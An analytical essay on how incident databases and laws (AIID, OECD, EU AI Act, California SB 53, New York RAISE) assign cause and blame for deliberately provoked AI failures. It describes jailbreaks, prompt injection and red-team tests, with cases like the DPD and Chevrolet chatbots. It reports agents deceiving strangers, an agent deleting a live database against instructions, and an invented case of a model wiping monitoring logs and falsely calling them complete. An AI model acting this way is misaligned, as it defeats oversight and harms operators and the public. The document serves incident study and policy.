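# Assigning cause and intent when AI failures are deliberately provoked

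## What a provoked AI failure is, and who takes part in it

A provoked failure, also called an adversarially elicited failure, is harmful or prohibited behaviour by an AI system that someone deliberately tried to bring about. That person may be a bored customer, a fraudster, a member of an online mob or a safety researcher. Such events are awkward for people who collect AI failures to learn from them. The person and the system each contributed something essential, but people filling in one widely used coding form are asked to name a single main cause.

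In an invented case, a furniture shop runs a public help channel on its website, where all visitors write into one shared conversation and a chatbot replies. A software company built the language model behind the chatbot. The shop licensed the model, wrote the chatbot's instructions and put it online. One evening, a man who isn't there to shop spends an hour coaxing the chatbot into ruder and ruder replies. Then a woman joins to ask about a late sofa, and the chatbot calls her an idiot.

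### The parties and their roles

The model produced the words. The software company is the developer, the shop is the deployer, the man is the provoker and the woman is the victim. One person or company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops and deploys ChatGPT, as Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If OpenAI built a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer would be the deployer and its customers would be the users.

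The person who provokes an AI failure can also be its victim. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, was trying to trace a parcel through the delivery firm DPD's chatbot. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, the chatbot failed to connect him with a human, so he asked it for a joke and then for a poem about how bad it was. He also got it to swear, although it had told him it wasn't allowed to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI component.

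The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that editors compile mainly from news reports, covers the affair in *Incident 631*. The entry lists DPD as developer, deployer and harmed party, and Beauchamp only as a harmed party. Its description mentions a malfunction after an update but none of Beauchamp's requests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its own monitor, with text generated by software. Its entry, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), mentions that Beauchamp "tested the bot's limits" but still classes the event as a malfunction. It is doubtful that the swearing hurt him much, since he wrote afterwards of "an entertaining 10 minutes", although he was no closer to finding his parcel.

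Editors of the AI Incident Database fill in fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but they have no separate field for someone who provokes a failure. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a deployer as anyone who "intentionally used the system", including attackers. If a man spends an hour breaking a furniture shop's chatbot, he and the shop could therefore both be listed as deployers. A narrower definition of a deployer, as the organisation that put the system into use, would include the shop but not the man.

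### Four kinds of provocation

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own rules. The man in the furniture shop's channel used one, and Beauchamp used a mild one.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user may be innocent and may never see the instructions. However, sources use the term differently. Hoffmann applies "prompt injection" to the prompts that users write to jailbreak a model. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the OECD summarises in its policy database, covers both "direct and indirect prompt injection". Someone coding a record from a news story that uses the term without explanation therefore cannot tell whether the user was the attacker or the target.

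In coordinated baiting, many people act together to push a system into a harmful output. In Hoffmann's example, trolls on TikTok mass-reported posts by influencers from minority groups so that the automated moderation would take the posts down, whether or not they broke any rule. No participant needs to do much or converse with a model.

A researcher provokes a failure in order to find, measure or fix it. The purpose is protective, but the test can still affect outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on a hacking exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers' own design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour to some degree, because they had opened internet access and had the models' misuse filters switched off. The testers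 meant to draw out hacking skill but had not asked for the deception of strangers that came with it, so this is a borderline case of a provoked failure. The AI Incident Database has a comparable entry from autumn 2026, Incident 1828, in which agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

### Cause, intent, responsibility and blame

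Records of provoked AI failures often fail to distinguish cause, intent, responsibility and blame. A cause is something that had to happen for the outcome to occur. Intent is what someone was aiming to do. Someone is responsible if they had the job of preventing the outcome, or have to answer for it and put it right. Blaming someone means judging that they deserve censure, which normally requires a fault such as malice or carelessness.

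The answers can point to different parties. In the furniture shop, the man wanted the chatbot to be rude, though he may never have meant it to be rude to the woman with the late sofa. Neither the shop nor the software company wanted it to be rude to anyone. The shop still owes her an apology and a repair, because it invited her into the channel. Whether it also deserves blame depends on facts not yet given. If the same thing had happened twice the week before and the staff had ignored it, most people would blame the shop as well as the man.

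The DPD entry shows how much information can be lost when these questions are treated as one. Automated classification recorded "AI" as the main cause and "Unintentional" as the intent. The form defines intent by whether the outcome was expected or unexpected "from pursuing a goal", but doesn't specify whose goal. DPD plainly did not intend the swearing, but Beauchamp had asked for it.

Intent also comes in degrees, which Hoffmann describes as a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents through negligence and reckless disregard to deliberate harm. She adds that outsiders rarely see enough of a company's decisions to place a case on this spectrum with certainty, so she treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This is a reasonable working rule, but it means that cases are sometimes labeled "unintentional" because evidence of intent is missing.

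Broader labels also mix these questions. Atherton and McGregor offer editors the lenses of misuse, failure and security, and the insult in the furniture shop fits all three. A person deliberately used an AI system to produce abuse, the system acted contrary to its task, and someone exploited a weakness in it. "Misuse" mainly describes a person's aim, while "failure" describes how a system performed, so choosing one label does not rule out the other. Atherton and McGregor accept that the lenses overlap and treat them as aids. They also warn that an AI system's involvement in a harm does not prove a technical defect, unlawful conduct by the developer or sole responsibility, since several parties may share responsibility.

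### The but-for test

The usual first test of causation is whether the outcome would still have happened without a given factor, with everything else held fixed. If it would not, the factor was a cause. Atherton and McGregor give AIID's editors a practical version, which is to consider whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority.

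In the furniture shop case, the provocation and the model's weakness both pass the test, so both are causes. Without the provoker, the woman would have asked about her sofa and got a delivery date. Without the weakness, the chatbot would have stayed polite through his hour of coaxing and would not have insulted her. "The user did it" and "the AI did it" are each true but incomplete, because each omits a condition without which the insult would not have happened. The shop's decision to put all its visitors into one conversation also passes the test, since in a private chat the chatbot would have insulted only the man.

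An investigator who applies the test imagines the same chatbot without the weakness. This comparison has some basis in practice, because developers do change how well their models resist attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that training methods against malicious attacks kept improving in 2025 and that prompt injections succeeded less often over time. But Hoffmann describes a trade-off in which guardrails that stop a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing some honest emails too. The chatbot without the weakness might therefore be one that turns away ordinary customers, or one that nobody yet knew how to build. The investigator has to decide which replacement to imagine, and that choice can change the result.

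The test also counts too many things as causes. The woman's question about her sofa passes, because she would not have been insulted if she had stayed away, and so does the late delivery that sent her there. Nobody would list either as a lesson for the shop. The test identifies necessary conditions but does not rank them, and determining how much each one contributed requires a different kind of numerical measure.

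The test makes the opposite error with crowds. Suppose a platform's software removes a post after 100 reports, and 500 people report it. The post would still have come down if any one of them hadn't reported it, so by the test no individual caused the removal, although the crowd obviously did. Philosophers call this overdetermination. One remedy is to ask what would have happened if nobody in the group had reported the post. This gives the sensible answer that the group caused the removal, but leaves open what each member contributed.

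Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, observe that this kind of causal claim is inherently counterfactual, and that the facts needed to settle it may be unavailable. For example, DPD pointed to its update, which implies that the older version would have refused to swear. Someone with access to that version could have checked by giving it the same requests, but an editor working from news stories could not. Even if a fault in the update were confirmed, Beauchamp's requests would still be a second cause.

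AIID's guide applies the but-for test only to the AI system, because the result helps editors decide whether an event belongs in the database. If an event passes, the AI system was a cause of it. A provoker may also have been a cause, but the routine check does not require editors to consider that.

### Incident schemes and the AI Incident Database

An incident scheme is the set of definitions, fields and rules that a database's editors use to decide which events to include and how to describe them. Schemes serve different purposes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates classifications of why an incident happened from classifications of the harm it did, and notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several such classifications, but no one has applied any of them to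 the whole database.

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is modelled on aviation's shared archive of accidents and incidents and on the numbered public list of software vulnerabilities that computer security relies on. The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), credits part of aviation's safety record to its archive and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. By mid-November 2026, the numbers assigned to AIID's records had passed 1,820.

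However, aviation's archive draws on flight logs and the findings of expert investigators, while AIID's editors rely mainly on public sources, which Paeth and colleagues list as media reports, legal allegations and other disclosures. The database does not independently adjudicate every claim it records. This is a serious limit for provoked failures, because the conversation leading up to a chatbot's insult may exist only in a chat log that no reporter has seen. Press coverage also favours spectacular failures, as Hoffmann notes, and a swearing chatbot makes a better news story than an error in a benefits calculation.

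Editors' choices also shape the AI Incident Database. The leaderboard on its *About* page credits lead editor Daniel Atherton with 902 new incidents and all anonymous contributors with 156, although Booth (2026) calls the database a crowd-sourced repository in *TIME*. Atherton (2026) acknowledges that some of the 148 records added from May to July 2026 came from working through older reporting, and that a concentrated batch came from Kosovo. A rise in one kind of incident may therefore reflect where an editor was looking that month.

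McGregor expected disputes about cause from the start. Incident 3 in the database covers the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. By 2020 it grouped 18 reports, and people still disagreed about how far technology or human factors were to blame. McGregor kept the competing accounts under one incident number and let outside groups add their own classifications.

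## When a provoked failure counts as an incident

Someone must decide whether a provoked failure belongs in an incident database before anyone can assign it a cause, and that decision already involves a judgement about cause. If the database's editors exclude every failure that a tester or prankster set out to produce, the remaining chatbot failures will appear to have been caused by the system or by chance. If they instead include every successful jailbreak, most entries will describe people who pushed a model until it failed, with nobody hurt.

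As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Its working definition covers events that caused harm and events that could have but didn't, while other schemes define incidents differently.

### Harm, near harm and hazard

AIID's editors admit any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Intent is not part of the definition, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm whether it was accidental, negligent or malicious. An event can therefore qualify even if someone provoked it. When a jailbreak is excluded, it is usually because it had no victim. Under the guide, an offensive chatbot reply is not automatically an incident, and editors look for something more, such as reliance on a false answer, a leak of private information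 or psychological injury.

By that standard, the man in the furniture shop's channel produced no incident while he was the only person reading. The insult to the woman might qualify, depending on how badly it upset her. The DPD affair has a stronger claim because AIID counts reputational injury as harm, and the entry lists DPD itself as a harmed party. The claim would be weak if Beauchamp were the only possible victim.

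An event counts as "near harm" only if the AI system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard stopped it. Atherton and McGregor also count a case in which a bank employee stops a victim who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

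Under this rule, an attack that the model refuses or a filter blocks will normally not count as an incident, but one that a bank employee happens to interrupt will. This is reasonable in a database of harms, but it means AIID mostly records safeguards when they fail, so nobody can use it to measure how often they work.

AIID can record events that don't qualify as incidents as "issues", meaning alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. By default, these include security demonstrations that harmed no one and papers showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. Failures that stay inside a test are also not incidents by default, but a test that reaches people outside it can still qualify. This is presumably why the Trajectory Labs test has an incident number.

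The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "use" means the definition also covers a system that worked perfectly and did what a malicious person asked of it. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of those harms. Because the bank employee intervened, the voice-cloning scam is an incident for AIID but a hazard for the OECD.

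Language models apply the OECD's definitions to news coverage, sorting each event, and then each article about it, into incident, hazard or unrelated. If the articles' labels differ, the event gets the most common label, so an event with three articles is classed as a hazard when two of them are. Whether a jailbreak counts as an incident can therefore depend on how journalists describe it.

The European Union's AI Act uses the same causal wording but sets a higher threshold. Its *Article 73* requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident, which means an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. Sidhu and colleagues list these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies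 must report infrastructure disruption within two days, a death within ten days and the other harms within fifteen days. Sidhu and colleagues add that the Act doesn't define "incident" on its own, although its definition of a serious incident relies on the word.

On the wording alone, "indirectly" seems to include cases where a jailbreaker's act came between the system and the harm, so a supplier could not easily argue that its system did not lead to the harm. But the duty covers only harm that has happened, and only some systems. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on these reports, leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose suppliers have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. A furniture shop's chatbot that insulted customers, even many of them, would almost certainly fall outside the Act's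 definition.

### The same deception in a test and in use

Unlike these definitions, California's has a clause that depends on whether somebody provoked the failure. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

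The remaining kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, legislators had by then narrowed some of the other categories to events that actually result in harm. That left deception as the law's only category that could give warning before harm occurs, and it qualifies only when it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

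An invented example shows what the exception does. A developer has its newest model maintain a set of servers, and a monitoring program logs every command the model runs. Researchers build a copy of the servers and give the model a goal that the log interferes with. The model deletes the inconvenient lines from the log and tells the researchers that the log is complete. Three weeks later, an engineer gives the same model a routine job on the real servers, and it again deletes inconvenient lines and tells the engineer that the log is complete.

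The clause requires an act to demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk. This is hard to meet, since the law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If both acts meet this requirement, the act on the real servers is a critical safety incident, and the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state. The act on the copied servers is not an incident, even if the model typed the same commands.

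The test result may still be disclosed. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. But the developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security, and a summary doesn't have to describe any particular act of deception.

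The exception has a good practical reason, which is that developers who had to file an incident report each time a test for deception succeeded would have a motive to run fewer or gentler tests. Cause also matters, because the researchers supplied the goal and the opportunity, and without them the model would have had no log to falsify. Nobody supplied a motive on the real servers, so what the model did there is better evidence of how it acts unprompted. The test still exposed the same weakness three weeks earlier, when the developer could have fixed it before anything was at stake.

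The exception is also limited to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". If researchers test a model's coding speed and the model falsifies a log, the exception does not seem to apply. Such side effects occurred in AISI's hacking exercise, but the clause probably would not have covered that episode, because it concerns deception aimed at the model's developer and the agents deceived strangers.

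SB 53 also has no exception for malicious users. If a customer jailbreaks a model and gets it to hide its activity from the developer's monitors, the event happens outside an evaluation and can count as an incident. An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on the State Senate's website, defined one kind of safety incident as a model autonomously behaving "other than at the request of" a user. Behavior that a jailbreaker requested would not have fit that category.

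The final version dropped this wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exception for evaluations. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In the invented case, New York's reporting period would start with the engineer's discovery on the real servers, as California's would.

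### Who ran the test, and where

SB 53 separates events inside a particular kind of evaluation from those outside it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides events more finely in its taxonomy of AI harm, one of the classifications hosted by the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four yes-or-no questions about tests and demonstrations. They combine two distinctions: whether the testers were users or were developers, producers or researchers, and whether the conditions were controlled or operational. Controlled conditions might mean an isolated computer or a test track for self-driving cars, while operational conditions closely resemble real use.

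CSET reasons that developers or researchers testing a system in a controlled setting are less likely to expose outsiders to harm. Harm is more likely when users do the testing, even in a controlled setting, because they may know the system less well. Tests by users in operational conditions typically carry the most risk. The questions also helped annotators agree, although Paeth and colleagues report that differences remained.

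The scheme is useful for provoked failures because it records both the event and its circumstances, which a simple exclusion would discard. But its four questions don't cover what the testers were trying to do. The answers are the same whether a shop tries out a chatbot with friendly questions or hires someone to make it swear. The scheme also fits casual provokers poorly. Beauchamp was testing DPD's chatbot in a loose sense, but it was already serving customers, and CSET places even operational tests before a system reaches its end users.

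AISI's exercise is harder to classify. Researchers ran it, so only the conditions are in doubt. It was a test, but it had open internet access. An annotator could defend labelling the conditions either "controlled" or "operational", and the choice would affect whether the episode looks like a breach of a safe setting or the foreseeable result of an unsafe one.

CSET's definition of AI harm also requires that an annotator can link the harm "directly" to the behaviour of an AI system, whereas the OECD and the EU accept indirect links. An annotator who interpreted "directly" strictly might exclude some chains of events with a provoker or a careless employee in the middle.

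### Separating how an event came to light from whether it did harm

Because it is so hard to separate tests from real events when deciding what to include, an incident database can instead include both and label them. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) does this. It catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools and permissions that people give them.

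For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, incident databases and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team put 52 leads without such support in a separate file. Each event or vulnerability gets one record, whether it is a malware campaign with thousands of victims or a single deleted database.

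Each record has separate fields for how the event came to light, whether any real party suffered a consequence, and the AI's causal role. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues code this as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper describing that attack has "real-world" in its title, but AIR lists it as demonstrated only because nobody documented harm to a customer.

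The two fields turn out to be closely related:

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an observed attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no adversary triggered it | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: a finder reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

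Only the safety failures by definition involve no adversary. The other 395 records, about four-fifths of the catalogue, mostly concern attacks that someone carried out, attempted or showed to be possible.

The overall share of records involving harm, 38%, is an average of two very different groups. Attacks in the wild and safety failures together make up 202 records, of which 179 (89%) involved harm. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 records, of which 5 (2%) involved harm. The overall share therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind people publish, and it doesn't measure how often someone gets hurt when an agent goes wrong.

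The share of AIR records with harm can change with how much security researchers publish, even if deployed agents become no safer or more dangerous. If researchers had published twice as many responsible disclosures, with harm equally rare among them, AIR would have 686 records, 186 of them with harm, and the share would fall to 27%. If they had published no disclosures or demonstrations, the share would have been 89%.

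A single prolific publisher can change the share of records that involve harm. Kumar and colleagues do much of their analysis on 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI itself acted, and 24% of these involved harm. Embrace the Red, an independent research website, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that website the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

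Even the 89% does not measure the risk of deployment, because AIR does not record how many agents were running or how often nothing happened. Events in the wild also tend to become public because they did damage, and an attack that fails quietly is unlikely to reach a news site or a court.

The five exceptions in the bottom two categories show that a demonstration can have victims. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another, researchers found 11,908 working credentials, and the affected companies had to revoke or replace keys. A rule that excluded all research from an incident database would omit these cases, while AIR's two fields let them keep both labels.

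Kumar and colleagues, though, leave generic text-only jailbreaks out of AIR unless a concrete security or safety control failed. They also require some mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use. The furniture shop's insult would probably not qualify, nor would most screenshots of a chatbot saying something outrageous on request. AIR therefore provides little evidence of how common such jailbreaks are or how much they matter.

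Kumar and colleagues, who compiled AIR, also have a commercial interest in the subject. All five list their affiliation as Anaconda, a software company, and the project's page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, an AI security firm. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents and that this is a conflict of interest in collecting and coding the records. A company that sells defences has reason to want a long list of attacks, but they draw attention to the 92 failures that had no attacker and warn repeatedly against using their counts as rates. They planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026.

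### Flaw reports and incident reports

Some demonstrations could be recorded as flaw reports instead of incident reports. A flaw report describes a weakness and how to trigger it, while an incident report describes an event and who was harmed. Computer security has long kept the two separate, and its numbered public list covers vulnerabilities, not attacks. The "issues" in the AI Incident Database serve part of the same purpose, and the database's explanation of that category classes an unexploited vulnerability as "not an incident".

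One argument for separate records is that flaw reports and incident reports serve different needs. If the weakness in the furniture shop's chatbot lies in the licensed model, every other business using that model has it too. A single flaw report could alert all of them and give the developer the steps to reproduce the problem. An incident report about one woman and her sofa would do neither very well, although it would show readers what the weakness can lead to. Separate records would also help keep readers from mistaking a count of 285 disclosures and demonstrations for 285 injuries.

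Separation is also fairer to researchers. AIID can list a researcher whose test did harm as a deployer, just as it can list an attacker, whereas a flaw report would list the same researcher as the finder.

The objection to a separate list is that it can hide warnings. Many flaws are, in the words of Paeth and colleagues, "incidents waiting to happen", and people who consult only the incident list will miss them until someone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields include near-miss reporting in their monitoring, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. If provoked failures count only after they do harm, some dangerous conditions may not be recorded in time to prevent it.

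For public databases, this objection is fairly easy to meet. AIID's visitors can search issues and incidents together, and AIR's users can include or exclude demonstrations. Databases mainly need to link a flaw to the later events that exploit it, so that a reader who finds a harm can see whether anyone had warned of it. AIR's curators list a disclosure and a later attack separately only when the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm, which at least makes such a link possible.

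The objection is stronger against reporting laws than against databases. Readers can search a database in several ways, but officials may never receive a report that developers don't have to send. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer that provokes its own model into serious deception has no duty to file an incident report, and neither law provides for a separate flaw report with its own deadline. Lawmakers could fill that gap by requiring developers to report grave test results without calling them incidents. This would bring back some of the incentive to avoid testing, so lawmakers would have to keep the threshold for reporting high and the consequences mild.

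## How incident records name the responsible party

How an incident database records who was behind a provoked failure depends heavily on the form being filled in. The man who broke the furniture shop's chatbot could be listed as a deployer, the main cause, an attacker or an external actor, and in some records he would not appear at all.

### The party fields of the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database uses one shared list of names for its developer, deployer, harmed party and implicated system fields, so a company can appear in several fields of the same record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pair a specific name with a reusable class, such as a particular law firm with "Law firms", so that readers can compare incidents.

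For many incidents, these fields are the only structured information about who took part. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that nearly every record includes these core fields, but the optional taxonomies are filled in inconsistently.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes an older, narrower AIID definition of deployers as the people or organisations "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world". A man who coaxes a shop's chatbot into swearing is not responsible for it in that sense, so records had no separate field for him. The broader definition in the October 2026 guide applies by default to new and actively revised records, and Atherton and McGregor want any broad cleanup of older ones to be a separate project. Until that cleanup is done, any count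 of deployers will mix the two definitions.

Editors did not always keep to the narrow definition. Richards and colleagues, who analysed 962 incidents from a March 2025 download, mention "unknown-hacker" as a possible entry in the deployer field. They recoded such entries as unknown, which suited their purpose of seeing whether the responsible parties were identifiable, but it put unnamed hackers in the same category as missing information. Under the current guide, editors should avoid "unknown" entries and use an informative class instead, such as "scammers".

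The AI Incident Database's fields can omit the person who provoked a failure, as in *Incident 622*. In December 2023, Chris Bakke got the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything he said. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. The entry names General Motors, OpenAI and the software firm Fullpath as developers; General Motors, the dealer and ChatGPT as deployers; and General Motors and the dealer as harmed parties. Bakke is in none of these fields. The description mentions "a user's crafted prompt", but his name appears only in the attached news reports. The entry also wrongly lists ChatGPT, a product, as a deployer, and Atherton and McGregor treat such misplacements as a high priority for correction.

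In September 2022, Twitter users similarly hijacked a bot that posted about remote jobs and made it repeat whatever they liked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* lists OpenAI as the developer and Stephan de Vries as the harmed party, but leaves the deployer blank. The blank may be a display fault, since the database's *Stephan de Vries* page lists him as both developer and deployer in the same incident. The Twitter users do not appear in any of the party fields.

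Incident records sometimes list the people who provoked a failure only as harmed parties. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 420* covers users who bypassed ChatGPT's content filters. It lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and a harmed party, but "ChatGPT users" only as a harmed party. The DPD entry also lists Beauchamp only as a harmed party.

People who deliberately do harm are easier to find in the records when they ran an AI system for their own ends. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tools* page includes an incident in which a Russian organisation allegedly used AI to spread disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US elections. The entry lists Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, as both developer and deployer. These five records are not a representative sample, but they suggest that someone who uses an AI system against other people is listed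 as a deployer, while someone who turns an organisation's own system against it tends to be missing or listed as a victim.

The omission carries over into research that relies on these fields. *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* (Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, 2025) draws a network of AIID's parties that links developers to the deployers of their systems, and links both groups to the people they allegedly harmed. For the Chevrolet incident, such a network would show OpenAI allegedly harming the dealer and General Motors allegedly harming itself, and it would omit Bakke.

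Richards and colleagues found that when companies commented on an incident only because a journalist or regulator had asked, they often blamed a third party or the user. Without a field for provokers, these excuses are also harder to check, because nobody can easily count how often the user had set out to cause the failure.

A separate provoker field would solve most of this. One objection is privacy, since many provokers are private individuals, but editors could enter a class of people, as they already do for scammers and deepfake creators. Editors might also have to guess at motives, which the guide tells them not to do. They would not have to guess about Bakke, because the description already includes his manipulation of the chatbot. In less clear cases, such as a customer who swears at a chatbot and gets sworn at in return, editors could leave the field empty.

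### One main cause: AI, Human or Other

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which AIID hosts, has a more direct field for the responsible party. The coder decides which entity "is presented as the main cause of the risk" and can choose only one of three values. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines them as follows:

- "AI" is for risks that arise from the system's own decisions or actions, "such as generating harmful content".
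- "Human" is for risks that arise from what people do, such as "choosing poor training data, intentional malicious design, or improper use of AI systems".
- "Other" is for cases where the main entity is neither of these, or is ambiguous.

The taxonomy began as a way to sort descriptions of risk rather than events. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository now holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. A risk described in a framework, such as that models may produce toxic text, is often listed with a single cause, but an actual event rarely comes with one. The taxonomy also builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2016) had not defined deployment, according to a note on the taxonomy's timing field, so the MIT team had to interpret the term themselves. The note does not connect the entity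 field to him.

Simon Mylius applied the taxonomy to AIID's incidents automatically. In July 2026 the page showed 988 classified incidents, with 699 (71%) under "AI", 281 (28%) under "Human" and 8 (less than 1%) under "Other".

A jailbreak fits two of the three values. The insult in the furniture shop belongs under "AI", because the chatbot generated harmful content, and under "Human", because the man used it improperly. "Other" is arguably the right choice, since its definition covers ambiguous cases. But only eight incidents are in that category, so almost every ambiguous case must have gone into one of the two large categories, and a reader of the totals cannot tell which ones.

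"Human" also covers people whose actions call for different responses. A developer who carelessly chose bad training data and a fraudster who jailbroke the finished model get the same code, though the first case calls for better data checks and the second for stronger safeguards or a closed account. If the person coding the furniture shop incident chose "Human", a reader would not know whether that meant the man who did the coaxing or the staff who put all visitors into one conversation.

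The published totals put 281 incidents under "Human" and, in a separate field for the type of risk, 283 under malicious actors and misuse. If these are nearly the same incidents, "Human" includes hardly any careless developers. If they are not, a good deal of malicious use must be recorded under "AI" or "Other". For example, if 60 of the "Human" incidents did not involve malicious use, 62 malicious-use incidents would have to be in those other two categories. The totals are not enough to tell which is true, but either way it would be misleading to read the 281 as a count of human error.

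Incident records can name different parties as the main cause of similar failures. In both the Chevrolet and Twitter incidents, members of the public typed instructions that overrode what the operator wanted. The automatic classification lists "AI" as the main cause of the Chevrolet incident and puts it under lack of capability or robustness. It lists "Human" as the main cause of the Twitter incident and puts it under security vulnerabilities and attacks.

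Both codes may be faithful to their sources, because the entity field records who "is presented" as the cause. AIID's description of the Twitter incident begins with a bot being "hijacked", while the Chevrolet description says the chatbot "humorously agreed" to a sale. The field therefore partly measures how an incident was described. This is useful for studying press coverage, but an engineer deciding what to fix could draw opposite lessons from two very similar pranks.

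### Misuse and attacks in CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann classifies incidents by how the harm came about instead of naming one main cause. In CSET's October 2025 study, she drew six mechanisms of harm from a close reading of more than 200 AIID incidents, then applied them to a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
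| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions | 4chan users making hateful recordings in celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker causes the system to behave harmfully | Users getting round ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain criminal instructions |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased output | Arkansas software miscalculating disabled people's hours of home care |
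| Failure of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule a bad output | Reviewers trusting voice software that had flagged 97% of English tests as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in an unsuitable setting | Starbucks scheduling software giving staff erratic hours |

The first three mechanisms are intentional and the rest are unintentional. This division separates some of the people whom "Human" groups together, since a malicious developer falls under harm by design and a malicious user under misuse. It is less useful for identifying careless developers. If a developer chooses poor training data and the model becomes biased, the result is classified as an AI failure, which doesn't show the developer's choice.

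Hoffmann classifies jailbreaks as attacks because the user gets around a safeguard. But she also notes that attacks often make misuse possible, and that one incident can involve several mechanisms. So if a fraudster jailbreaks a model and then uses it to write phishing emails, the jailbreak is an attack and writing the emails is misuse. A coder who can record both keeps all the important information.

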